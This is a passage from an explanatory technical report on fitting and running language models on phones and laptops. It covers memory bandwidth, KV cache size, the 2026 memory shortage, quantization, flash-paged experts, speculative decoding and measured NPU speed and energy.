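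A model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each needs 1.5 GB to store them. Activations add little. If the phone processes 256 tokens at a time, the widest grid in the earlier feed-forward example holds 256 × 8,192 16-bit numbers, or 4 MB, and the software can reuse that space in every layer. The KV cache grows with the length of the text, so it can be tiny or larger than the model.

In decode, the chip has to read all of those weights for each new token, so

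tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

The iPhone 17 Pro's A19 Pro chip can read 76.8 GB per second from memory, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026). Dividing that by the 3-billion-parameter model's 1.5 GB gives a ceiling of about 51 tokens per second. Memory speed also limits servers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that even the fastest server memory can't give a single user more than a few tens of tokens per second from a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights.

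The arithmetic is easy by comparison. Each token takes one multiply-accumulate per weight, or 6 billion operations, so 51 tokens per second need about 0.3 TOPS. That is less than 1 percent of what a 50-TOPS NPU offers, and doubling the NPU's rating wouldn't raise the token rate. The phone CPU that Cai and colleagues tested, at just under 0.4 TOPS, has roughly enough arithmetic speed for this rate.

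In prefill, arithmetic limits speed instead. A 1,000-token prompt needs 6 trillion operations, which take at least 0.12 seconds at 50 TOPS, while reading the weights once takes 0.02 seconds. On a 0.4-TOPS CPU, the same prompt would take 15 seconds.

Servers get around the decode limit by answering many people at once, so each weight they read helps compute a token in every reply. A phone normally can't do this because it has only one user and one reply to write.

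A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its parameters, but its speed limit depends on how many are active for each token. Qualcomm's example has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so it takes up as much memory as any other 30-billion-parameter model but has the same 51-token ceiling as the small model above.

### How close real devices come

On the Xiaomi 15, Cai and colleagues measured DRAM bandwidth of 57 to 60 GB per second for both the CPU and the GPU. Including scaling factors, the weights of Llama 3.2-3B take up about 1.8 GB and those of Qwen 2.5-7B about 4.3 GB, which limits the models to about 33 and 14 tokens per second, respectively. The CPU reached 27 and 13, so the formula works well for the CPU.

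The NPU's bandwidth is harder to predict because it depends on how the program accesses memory. Direct access to DRAM reached only 39.7 GB per second, less than the CPU or GPU. The DMA engine reached 74 GB per second, more than either, for blocks larger than 1 MB. With double buffering, a program can use nearly all of the DMA bandwidth.

*LazyWeights* (2026), which describes a compression method for small devices, gives a fuller version of the formula:

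time per token ≈ max(weight bytes / DRAM bandwidth, arithmetic time) + bytes read from storage / storage bandwidth

The last term is zero if the model fits in DRAM, but otherwise it soon dominates. Reading 1 GB per token from flash storage at 4 GB per second adds a quarter of a second, which keeps the model below four tokens per second. The "max" accounts for chips that calculate very slowly. On the Nano, one of the two NVIDIA boards in *LazyWeights*, the calculations took longer than the reading, so shrinking the weights saved little time.

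### The KV cache

An attention layer has several "heads", each of which compares tokens in its own way. The keys and values they save for earlier tokens take up

KV cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses this formula, in which the 2 stands for one key and one value. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At 16 bits per number, each token adds 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 147 kB. The nine-token prompt to Anna would need 1.3 MB. A conversation of 32,768 tokens, about the length of a short novel, would need 4.8 GB, more than twice the size of the model's 4-bit weights.

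A long text also slows the model down, because the chip reads the cache as well as the weights for every new token. With a memory bandwidth of 76.8 GB per second, Qwen3-4B can generate at most about 38 tokens per second at the start of a conversation and 11 at the end of that long one. The cache becomes larger than the weights at around 13,600 tokens.

The size of the KV cache is a growing problem for local models that reason at length before they answer. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) says this reasoning is pushing contexts from about 1,000 tokens toward 100,000 or even a million. With Qwen3-4B, the cache for 100,000 tokens would take up 14.7 GB, more than all the memory in an iPhone.

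Model designers can shrink the cache by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen3-4B, 32 heads share 8 sets, so the cache is a quarter of the size it would be without sharing. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) describes this kind of sharing as essential on small devices. Newer designs shrink the cache further. The 4-billion-parameter model in *Tandem* needs only about 32 kB per token, based on the figures given earlier, so 32,768 tokens would take about 1 GB. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ more than fourfold in how much text they can handle on the same phone.

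### Why an app can't use all the memory

Apple doesn't advertise how much memory its phones have, but MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026) found 12 GB for both models in Apple's developer software. The operating system, the camera, the screen and background apps all need some of this memory. If one app took nearly all of it, iOS would have to close the other apps, which people expect to find as they left them.

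iOS therefore shuts down any app that goes over its limit. Apple publishes no figure for the limit and lets developers ask for more, but about half the total, or 6 GB on a 12 GB iPhone, is a reasonable working estimate. If the model has a cache like Qwen3-4B's, 8,192 tokens take 1.2 GB of that. With a few hundred megabytes for activations and the app itself, about 4.5 GB remains for weights, which is enough for 8 billion of them at 4 bits plus scaling factors.

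Dexter (2026), in *«Новый чип A20 Pro — это просто зверь»*, reports that an enthusiast, Adrien Grondin, ran the 27-billion-parameter Bonsai-27B entirely on an iPhone 18 Pro. At 4 bits per weight, the model would need 13.5 GB, more memory than the phone has. To fit in 6 GB, its weights would have to average less than 1.8 bits each, so the parameter count alone is a poor guide to the quality of its answers. The model ran about twice as fast as on an iPhone 17 Pro, although memory bandwidth rose by only 50%. Perhaps the older chip was limited by the arithmetic needed to unpack such compact weights.

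### What current devices can hold

The table gives rough limits for late 2026. The limits are based on 4-bit weights with scaling factors, and an app that can use half of a phone's memory, 10 GB of a laptop's 16 GB, or 96 GB of a desktop's 128 GB. The speed column is for short prompts and models that use all their weights for every token.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Largest practical model | Decode ceiling for that model |
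|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range phone (iPhone 17e) | 8 GB | about 68 GB/s (estimate) | 5 billion parameters | 24 tokens/s |
| Flagship phone (iPhone 18 Pro) | 12 GB | 115 GB/s | 8 billion | 26 tokens/s |
| Thin laptop (Apple M6) | 16 GB | 170 GB/s | 14 billion | 22 tokens/s |
| Large-memory desktop (AMD Ryzen AI Halo) | 128 GB | about 256 GB/s (estimate) | 150 billion | 3 tokens/s |

The iPhone 17e's memory capacity comes from TechInsights' *The Apple iPhone Unveiled*, and the M6's bandwidth comes from MacRumors. The laptop's 16 GB is Microsoft's minimum for Copilot+ PCs. Some Android flagships, including all four phones that Cai and colleagues tested, also have 16 GB, which would raise the limit to about 11 billion parameters.

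Capacity limits the phones. An 8-billion-parameter model on the iPhone 18 Pro can already generate text faster than most people read, but the phone has no room for a bigger one. The desktop is limited by bandwidth instead. It has more than ten times the iPhone's memory but little more than twice the bandwidth, so a model that filled its memory would run very slowly if it used every weight for every token. Mixture-of-experts models suit such machines well because they use only some of their weights for each token. A 150-billion-parameter model with 10 billion active parameters could reach about 45 tokens per second.

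### Which memory the iPhone 18 Pro uses

Apple says the A20 Pro has 50 percent more memory bandwidth than the A19 Pro but gives no absolute figure. Dexter reports 115.2 GB per second, which matches that increase, and 12 GB of LPDDR5X, the standard memory in recent flagship phones. Triggs mentions reports that the memory is instead LPDDR6, which is newer and more expensive.

Peak bandwidth is the width of the memory connection times the transfer rate. The A19 Pro's 76.8 GB per second is 64 bits × 9,600 million transfers per second, divided by 8 to get bytes. Widening the connection to 96 bits at the same rate gives exactly 115.2 GB per second. Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine* also suggests that a 96-bit LPDDR5X connection would match the 50 percent gain. Tom's Hardware's *Apple A20 Pro powers iPhone Duo, 18 Pro* reports that Apple calls the connection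 the widest in any iPhone.

The disagreement began with leaks before the launch. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, describes one leaker who read the plans as 96-bit LPDDR5X at 8,533 million transfers per second. That would give 102 GB per second, a third more than before, which is too little to match Apple's claim. LPDDR6 is harder to rule out. At its lowest standard rate of 10,667 million transfers per second, a 96-bit connection would deliver about 114 GB per second after overhead, a gain Apple could fairly round to 50 percent.

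LPDDR5X still seems more likely. MacRumors cites reports that Apple was buying a fast grade of it from Samsung for the iPhone 18 line, and infers from the M6's modest gain in bandwidth that the Mac chip uses it too. The type of memory hardly matters for language models, because with either one the ceiling for the 3-billion-parameter model rises from 51 tokens per second to about 76.

### Why phones don't use server memory

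AI servers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside the processor. A single stack of HBM4, the latest generation, has a 2,048-bit connection, more than 20 times as wide as the iPhone 18 Pro's probable 96 bits. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) lists eight such stacks per GPU.

The many connections in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) need special packaging, usually a slab of silicon underneath both the processor and the memory, which takes up space and adds cost. HBM has also become more expensive per gigabyte with each generation, while the price of ordinary DRAM fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. A server can spread the expense over thousands of users, but a phone's owner would pay for all of it and might use it for a few minutes a day.

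Even if the price were acceptable, heat would be a problem. If moving one bit took only 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), reading 1 TB per second would use 32 watts, far more than a phone without a fan can get rid of for long.

### The memory shortage

Phones and AI servers use different types of DRAM, but they compete for supply because the same manufacturers make both. The market researcher IDC (2026) dates the current shortage to late 2025. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) cites a finding by the research firm TrendForce that manufacturers keep shifting capacity to servers, where demand and profits are high, and that phone makers' allocations remain tight. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will make up 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

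Phone makers now pay several times as much for memory as they used to. TechInsights estimated in mid-2026 that Apple's cost for a 12 GB LPDDR5X chip had risen from $39 before the shortage to $145, according to Wccftech. Wccftech also reports that Sigmaintell, another research firm, put the price at $77.10 in the first quarter of 2026 and $145.90 in the second. At about $12 per gigabyte, the 15 GB that a 30-billion-parameter model needs at 4 bits would cost a phone maker around $180, compared with less than $50 before the shortage.

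Memory rose from about 10 percent to 34 percent of the component cost of a 256 GB iPhone Pro in a year, and TrendForce expects it to pass 40 percent in the first half of 2027, according to The Standard's *Apple to sacrifice margins to sustain shipments*. Makers of cheaper phones have the same problem and less profit to absorb it. In August, IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall 27.2 percent year over year in the second half of 2026. *Memory price surge clouds peak season* (Wang, 2026) reports a forecast that shipments from Chinese brands will fall more than 35 percent in the fourth quarter.

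Memory sizes have stopped growing because of the memory shortage. The iPhone 18 Pro has the same 12 GB as its predecessor, although Apple doubled its Neural Engine, and MacRumors links the unchanged memory to the shortage. Microsoft's cheapest new Surface computers, with 8 GB, fit the same pattern. The arithmetic hardware in these devices keeps improving, but the largest model they can hold stays the same, so compressing models is more valuable than adding another few dozen TOPS.

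The larger on-chip memory in Qualcomm's redesigned Hexagon barely changes how much DRAM a model needs, although TechRadar's *Qualcomm's new Snapdragon chipset* presents the redesign as a way to ease the DRAM shortage by relying less on DRAM for AI.

Memory prices are still rising, though more slowly. TrendForce expected contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 to rise 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for flash, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). It forecast that quarterly DRAM increases would shrink from 5–10 percent to 0–5 percent in 2027, as EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported on November 18. A week later TrendForce lowered its 2027 forecast, and on November 27 it predicted that prices would start to fall in early 2028 if growth in server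 shipments slows, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). If that is right, phone makers will have little reason to add much memory before 2028, though Qualcomm's unnamed AI customers hope to run a 100-billion-parameter model on a phone by then.

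## How large models are made to fit on small devices

One app on a 12 GB phone can use about 6 GB of memory, which holds only 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, before counting the KV cache. Developers fit larger models onto phones by storing each weight in fewer bits or by keeping most of the weights in flash storage.

### Quantization worked by hand

In a simple form of 4-bit quantization, the software stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7 and multiplies it by a scaling factor, shared by a group of weights, when the model runs. The scaling factor is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7. The table shows eight weights rounded this way, first as one group and then as two groups of four.

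| Original weight | One group of eight (scale 0.30) | Two groups of four (scales 0.05 and 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 × 0.30 = 0 | 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 |
| −0.35 | −1 × 0.30 = −0.30 | −7 × 0.05 = −0.35 |
| 0.07 | 0 × 0.30 = 0 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| 0.28 | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 | 6 × 0.05 = 0.30 |
| −0.14 | 0 × 0.30 = 0 | 0 × 0.30 = 0 |
| 0.21 | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 |
| 2.10 | 7 × 0.30 = 2.10 | 7 × 0.30 = 2.10 |
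| −0.90 | −3 × 0.30 = −0.90 | −3 × 0.30 = −0.90 |

The one large weight, 2.10, forces a coarse scale on every weight in its group. When the group is split, the top four weights no longer share that scale, and their average error falls from 0.065 to 0.015.

Smaller groups need more scaling factors. With 4-bit weights, a 16-bit factor for every four weights would double the storage to 8 bits per weight. A factor for every 32 weights raises it to only 4.5 bits.

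Qualcomm's QNN software doesn't support groups this small. It uses one scaling factor for a whole matrix or for each channel, which is all the weights that feed one output (2,048 in the earlier example). Hao and colleagues compared two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The version with small groups solved 15.9 percent of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 32.6 percent of the easier school problems in GSM8K. The per-channel version solved 2.1 and 3.4 percent. Different programs quantized the two versions, so group size may not explain the whole gap.

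### Why it helps to round during training

Rounding each weight to the nearest value isn't always best for the model. Suppose a neuron uses only the weights −0.14 and 0.21 from the table, and both inputs are 1. The output should be 0.07, but the weights round to 0 and 0.30, so it is 0.30. Rounding 0.21 down to 0 instead would increase that weight's error from 0.09 to 0.21, but the output would be 0, which is much closer to 0.07.

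Quantization-aware training can find weights that work well after rounding. The software keeps a precise copy of every weight but calculates each output with the rounded values, so the training error includes the effect of rounding. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.3, a weight of 0.21 becomes 0.3. If rounding it to 0 would give a lower error, training would push the precise weight down until it fell below 0.15 and rounded to 0.

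Apple (2025) used this method to compress its 3-billion-parameter on-device model to 2 bits per weight. The training software replaces each weight w with

ŵ = s × (clamp(round(w/s + z), q_min, q_max) − z)

where s is the scaling factor, z shifts the range of allowed values, and "clamp" moves anything outside the range to its nearest end. Rounding creates a difficulty, because a tiny change in w usually leaves ŵ unchanged, so training gets no signal about which way to move the weight. The usual fix, which Apple also used, is to ignore the rounding step when calculating the adjustment and apply the result to the precise copy.

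Apple also made the scaling factor trainable:

s = f × max|w| / q_max

If training lowers f below 1, the largest weights are cut off, but the available values are closer together, where most of the weights are. This tradeoff matters a lot with 2 bits, which allow only four values. Apple found that training was smoother with −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 (times s) than with −2, −1, 0 and 1. It then froze the compressed weights and trained small add-on matrices, called adapters, to recover some of the lost quality.

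After all these steps, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, fell from 67.8 at 16 bits to 64.4 at 2 bits. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the score fell from 85.1 to 82.3. The weights shrank from about 6 GB to roughly 0.75 GB, or slightly more because one table of weights stayed at 4 bits.

Rounding after training takes less computation and works nearly as well at higher precision. Apple's server model lost only 0.8 points on MMLU when compressed this way to about 3.6 bits per weight. The losses become serious below about 3 bits. *Scaling Post-Training Ternarisation to Qwen3-8B* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model converted to roughly 1.64 bits per weight after training kept 78.5 percent of its capability above random guessing. Apple's on-device model, which was trained to use 2-bit weights, kept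 about 92 percent of its MMLU score above the 25 points expected from guessing among four answers. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ and Apple used more bits.

Conversion after training still suits developers who have a finished open-weight model and little money. *RoleQ* (2026) describes a method that converts an 8-billion-parameter model to about 1.6 bits per weight in three to four hours on one data-center GPU.

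Developers go below 4 bits to fit more weights in the same memory. A 6-billion-parameter model at 2 bits takes up as much space as a 3-billion-parameter one at 4 bits. In a ternary model, each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1 times a scaling factor. Choosing among three values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. According to *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026), earlier research found that 2-bit and ternary models offer a better trade-off between accuracy and size than 1-bit or 4-bit ones.

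The advertised number of bits per weight can be misleading. The 8-billion-parameter model with 1.64 bits of information per weight had a file size of 8.24 GiB, about five times what that number implies, partly because the method left some weights unquantized. *RoleQ* found that the released code for a competing ternary method produced models that took up 4.15 to 4.65 bits per weight in memory. Comparing models by the gigabytes they occupy while running is safer.

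### Bonsai 27B

The most extreme compression of a large model for phones so far is Bonsai 27B, which PrismML (2026) released on July 14 and which is based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6 27B. The smaller version stores each weight as just a plus or minus sign. Each group of 128 weights also shares a 16-bit scaling factor, so the average is 1 + 16/128, or 1.125 bits per weight. The larger version is ternary, meaning each weight takes one of three values.

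PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* gives these scores on 15 benchmarks:

| | Original, 16-bit | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 54 GB | 5.9 GB | 3.9 GB |
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Instruction following | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| Average | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

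An average loss of 9 points is small for a model one-fourteenth the size, but the loss varies by task. PrismML writes that tool calling stays "within a few points of full precision". That is exaggerated even for the ternary version and wrong for the 1-bit version, which loses 14 points. The model card, reposted as Hugging Face's *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*, splits the tool-use score into two tests. The 1-bit model lost 6 points on a test of function calls and 22 on τ²-bench, which requires completing whole customer-service tasks.

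Small losses in accuracy compound over long tasks. A model that gets 98 percent of steps right finishes a 20-step task without an error about 67 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that falls to 36 percent. This is a problem for phone agents, which chipmakers now promote as a main use of their NPUs.

The model card also shows that a single benchmark can miss damage from compression. An ordinary "2-bit" version of the same Qwen model, which actually uses 2.8 bits per weight, scored 88.9 on a revised version of MMLU, compared with 82.8 for the 1-bit Bonsai. But on the 2026 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it scored 57.5, compared with Bonsai's 87.1. Long calculations reveal errors that short factual questions miss, so Apple's results on MMLU and IFEval are weak evidence of how well its 2-bit model reasons through many steps.

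All these scores come from PrismML. As a partial check, the Hugging Face page for a competing model, Mach-1 Small, lists ternary Bonsai as keeping 93.6 percent of the original's performance on 12 benchmarks, close to PrismML's figure of about 95 percent on 15. But it is unclear from the page who ran the tests, and there is no result for the 1-bit version that fits on a phone.

On an iPhone 17 Pro Max, the 1-bit model generates about 11 tokens per second. The phone's memory bandwidth would allow almost 20, which fits the earlier suggestion that unpacking such compact weights takes much of the time.

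The model card also lists a context of 262,000 tokens, far more than a 12 GB iPhone can hold. With Apple's MLX software, the model needs 5.9 GB for a 4,000-token context and 6.3 GB for 10,000 tokens. PrismML puts the memory limit for an app at about 6 GB, which leaves room for roughly 6,000 tokens. Storing the KV cache at 4 bits would make room for around 25,000.

PrismML's tables compare Bonsai with other versions of 27- and 31-billion-parameter models, most of which no phone can run. The most useful comparison for a phone would be with an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which also fits, taking up about 4.5 GB.

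Compression is improving quickly. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*, from September 2026, reports that a new ternary model averages 83.9, compared with 85.4 for its uncompressed original, Qwen3.8 27B. The new model slightly outperforms the uncompressed Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 83.6 on the same tests. But at 5.9 GB, it would use almost all the memory an app is allowed on a 12 GB iPhone, leaving little for processing tokens.

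### Why mixture-of-experts models still need the space

A mixture-of-experts model has to store all its experts, even though each token uses only a few, because the next token may need different ones.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 40 layers with 256 experts each. In every layer, a small network called a router scores the experts for the current token and picks eight. One token therefore uses 320 of the model's 10,240 experts, or about 3 percent. Each router chooses its experts only after the previous layer has finished, so the software can't reliably load the right ones in advance. At 4 bits per weight, the experts take up 18 of the model's 20 GB.

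A mixture of experts with ternary weights can solve the storage problem for medium-sized models. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* mentions Maple, a ternary model with 20 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. Stored as compactly as ternary Bonsai, it would take up about 4.3 GB, and generating each token would require reading only about 0.2 GB. Larger models, or phones with less free memory, need another solution.

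### Keeping experts in flash storage

Phones have far more flash storage than DRAM, so an app can keep a mixture-of-experts model's experts in flash and load only the ones it needs into memory. In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) tried this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The app used between 1.9 and 2.7 GiB of memory, although the model's files take up 20 GB. In separate tests on a Mac, the model's replies were identical whether the software kept swapping experts or had enough memory to keep every expert it loaded.

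The drawback is speed. Each expert takes up about 1.7 MiB, so the phone must read 540 MiB for a token if none of its 320 experts are in memory. The phone generated 2.2 to 3.2 tokens per second in very short runs and 1.8 to 2.1 over 512 tokens. It also processed the prompt one token at a time, so even a 340-token prompt would delay the reply by around two minutes.

A common caching policy discards the expert that has gone unused for longest, but it helps only if the cache is large enough. Under this policy, a 512 MiB cache, which holds 303 experts, never contained the expert that was needed. Each layer runs again only after the other 39 have run, and in the recorded runs at least 312 other experts were used between two uses of the same one, so it had already been discarded. A 576 MiB cache, which holds 341 experts, supplied 39 percent of the experts from memory. Discarding experts at random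 worked better in the 512 MiB cache, which then supplied 19 percent.

Reading data isn't the only bottleneck in this system. The larger cache cut the amount of data read by about 40 percent, but total time fell by only 8 to 16 percent in four of five valid comparisons and rose in the fifth. Shams also warns that the phone may have served some reads from its own file cache, so the results can't be used to calculate the speed of its flash storage.

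### Apple's routing per prompt

In June 2026 Apple announced a model designed around this limit. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters in flash storage and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. Apple reserves it for its most capable devices and also offers AFM 3 Core, an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model.

The larger model works like this:

1. Weights that every request uses, including a large set of "shared experts", stay in DRAM.
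2. A small network processes the prompt and selects a set of additional experts to suit it.
3. The device copies those experts from flash into DRAM, where they join the shared weights to form an ordinary, smaller model.
4. That model writes the reply. From time to time, it pauses to select a new set of experts.

Apple doesn't give the number of bits per weight. At 2 bits, the figure used in 2025, the whole model would take 5 GB of flash storage, and the active part would need between 0.25 and 1 GB of DRAM. The savings matter because the model is built into the operating system and has to share memory with whatever app is open.

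The benefit of choosing experts less often is easy to calculate:

extra time per token = bytes loaded / (flash bandwidth × tokens between selections)

Suppose that each selection loads 0.5 GB and the flash storage reads 4 GB per second, so one load takes an eighth of a second. For a 200-token reply:

| New experts chosen | Number of loads | Time spent on loading |
|---|---|---|
| For every token | 200 | 25 seconds |
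| Every 50 tokens | 4 | 0.5 seconds |
| Once per prompt | 1 | 0.125 seconds |

Once the experts are in DRAM, reading them is much faster. If the active part totals 1 GB, an iPhone 18 Pro could read it about 115 times per second. Apple doesn't say how often the model selects new experts, but even selecting them every 50 tokens would add only 2.5 milliseconds per token.

In exchange, the model is less flexible than one that routes each token separately, which can use one set of experts for a line of code and another for the French comment beside it. Apple's model selects one set to suit the whole passage, based mostly on the prompt and before it has written the reply. If the reply changes subject, the model keeps using the same experts until the next selection, even if others would be more suitable. The large proportion of shared experts reduces this problem, but it also leaves less of the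 active model that can specialize.

Developers also have to train a model for this kind of routing from the start or adapt it afterwards, whereas Shams's slower method works on an existing open-weight model without retraining.

Apple's published results don't show how much quality Core Advanced gives up. The examples cover only speech, with 1 billion active parameters. Listeners rated the model's voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing system. Graders preferred its dictation 44.7 percent of the time and the existing system's 17.6 percent. Neither test compares its writing or reasoning with that of the 3-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core. Such a comparison would show whether the extra 17 billion parameters are worth storing.

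### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding, which Microsoft's Phi Silica uses on laptops, speeds up decode by putting some of the idle arithmetic hardware to work.

A small, fast "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. Suppose the reply so far is "I'm running about" and the draft model predicts "ten minutes behind schedule". The main model would also have produced "ten" and "minutes", but then "late". The software keeps the first two words, adds "late" and discards the rest of the prediction. One pass of the main model has produced three tokens, and the text is the same as it would have produced alone. When a model picks tokens partly at random, a slightly different acceptance rule keeps the probabilities of all possible replies the same.

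If the main model accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft model makes k guesses at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

If the draft model makes four guesses and each has an 80 percent chance of being accepted, a round produces about 3.4 tokens on average. The speedup is smaller because drafting and checking take time. The draft model for Bonsai 27B makes four guesses at a time, and the average accepted length is about 3.6 tokens. On an NVIDIA H100, a data-center GPU, this made decoding only 1.37 times as fast, so each round must have taken at least 2.6 times as long as an ordinary pass. PrismML leaves the feature off by default on Apple chips, where checking takes too long for the feature to save time yet. Bonsai's draft model also takes up about 0.5 GB of memory.

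Speculative decoding suits some mixture-of-experts models better than others. If the guessed tokens need different experts, the chip has to read several sets of experts to check those tokens, which reduces the savings. Apple's routing is per prompt, so all the guessed tokens can use the same experts.

### Sampling several answers at once

A phone can also use the spare rows of Hexagon's matrix unit to improve answers, rather than speed them up, by generating several at once. Hao and colleagues tested two ways of choosing among them. In best-of-N, the model generates several complete answers and a separate scoring model picks the best. In beam search, the scoring model rates the partial answers after each step, so the phone can drop weak ones early.

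On mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 using best-of-N beat the 7-billion-parameter version answering once, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version likewise beat the 3-billion-parameter one. With beam search, Llama 3.2 1B matched or slightly beat the 3-billion-parameter version while using similar computing resources. The phone's GPU was faster than the NPU when generating a single answer, but the NPU produced more total tokens per second when generating many.

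The memory savings are smaller than these results suggest. The scoring model also has 1.5 billion parameters, so it and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen together need about as much memory as the 3-billion-parameter model they replace, if all the models use the same number of bits per parameter. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model would still save memory. The phone also has to store separate KV cache entries for each answer as the answers diverge.

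A phone can avoid the scoring model by choosing the most common answer, but this works only for questions with a short, definite answer, such as a number. Ten drafts of a message to Anna would probably all be different, so choosing among them would still require a scoring model or the user.

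## Measured speed, energy use and heat

With good software, a phone's NPU processes prompts and images several times as fast as the CPU and uses less energy. The CPU usually generates the reply faster. Published tests seem to contradict each other on both points, mostly because they used different software, and few ran long enough for the phone to get hot.

### Images and start-up time

*Phase Matters* (Murthy, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested FastVLM-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures, on a Snapdragon 8 Elite with the LiteRT software. Each request contained one picture and a 64-token prompt, and the model generated a 128-token reply.

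| | CPU | NPU |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 121 tokens/s | 197 tokens/s |
| Decode | 95 tokens/s | 113 tokens/s |
| Start-up after the app restarts | 84 ms | 536 ms |
| Whole request, model ready | 3.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Whole request, full cold start | 4.2 s | 26.8 s |

The NPU was 1.64 times as fast as the CPU in prefill and 1.18 times as fast in decode. The half-second start-up hardly matters, because the NPU saves 1.3 seconds on every request. A full cold start takes much longer, because the software has to compile the model for the NPU again. An app would then need about 17 more requests to make up the lost time. It can avoid recompiling by keeping the compiled model in storage.

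The vision encoder, the part of such a model that turns a picture into tokens, gains far more from the NPU. Across four encoders, the NPU took 14 to 104 milliseconds per picture, the GPU 99 to 436 and the CPU 638 to 2,286. The NPU was 20 to 45 times as fast as the CPU, but it ran in INT8 and the others in FP16, so the number format accounts for some of the gap.

Murthy and colleagues also report that the NPU used 2.52 times less energy per request. This figure is uncertain because the phone was on mains power and the sensor measured current at the battery, so it could have missed power that came straight from the charger. The temperatures are consistent with lower energy use. Over 100 consecutive requests, the chip averaged 41 °C with the NPU and 51 °C with the CPU.

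### Why the NPU lost in another test

Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. They ran four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 4-bit weights on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, using llama.cpp and prompts of about 1,281 tokens. In prefill, the main matrix multiplications took 1.27 to 1.62 times as long on the NPU as on six CPU cores. In decode, the NPU did them about 1.6 times as fast as the CPU, but decode as a whole was only 1.05 to 1.20 times as fast. With Llama 3.2-3B, for example, the decode operators took 19.6 seconds on the CPU and 17.2 with the NPU. Operators that llama.cpp couldn't run on the NPU, mainly attention, ran on the CPU instead and took 5.4 of those 17.2 seconds.

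The NPU also used more battery charge than the CPU alone, by 22 percent with a 321-token prompt and 51 percent with a 1,281-token prompt.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the slow prefill. llama.cpp's Hexagon kernels (the code that carries out each operator on a given processor) were less polished than its CPU kernels. The 8 MB scratchpad limited how efficiently the software could split large matrices into tiles. Each fallback to the CPU also required extra copying and rearranging of data.

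The kernels were probably the main problem. Cai and colleagues ran the same Llama model with both llama.cpp and Alibaba's MNN on a Xiaomi 14, which has the same chip. The table gives their results in tokens per second, with 256 tokens in each phase.

| Program | CPU prefill | NPU prefill | CPU decode | NPU decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 59 | 15 | 17 | 4 |
| MNN | 113 | 440 | 24 | 8 |

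MNN's prefill on the NPU was 29 times as fast as llama.cpp's, although both have the same 8 MB of scratchpad and run attention on the CPU. The main difference is that MNN uses Qualcomm's own kernels, which, unlike llama.cpp's, run large multiplications on the matrix unit.

Li and colleagues measured a small decode gain from using the NPU with llama.cpp, while Cai and colleagues measured a large loss on the same chip with the same model. The two teams used different CPU settings and probably different versions of llama.cpp, so neither result reliably indicates how the current version performs.

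### Energy per token

Cai and colleagues also measured the energy the whole chip used per token. These are their results for Qwen 2.5-1.5B on a OnePlus 15, again with 256 tokens in each phase. A millijoule (mJ) is a thousandth of a joule.

| Processor and program | Prefill, tokens/s | Prefill, mJ per token | Decode, tokens/s | Decode, mJ per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, llama.cpp | 300 | 15 | 56 | 97 |
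| GPU, llama.cpp | 755 | 11 | 50 | 140 |
| NPU, Qualcomm's GENIE | 1,464 | 5.6 | 23 | 320 |
| NPU, MLLM | 967 | 4.1 | 34 | 87 |

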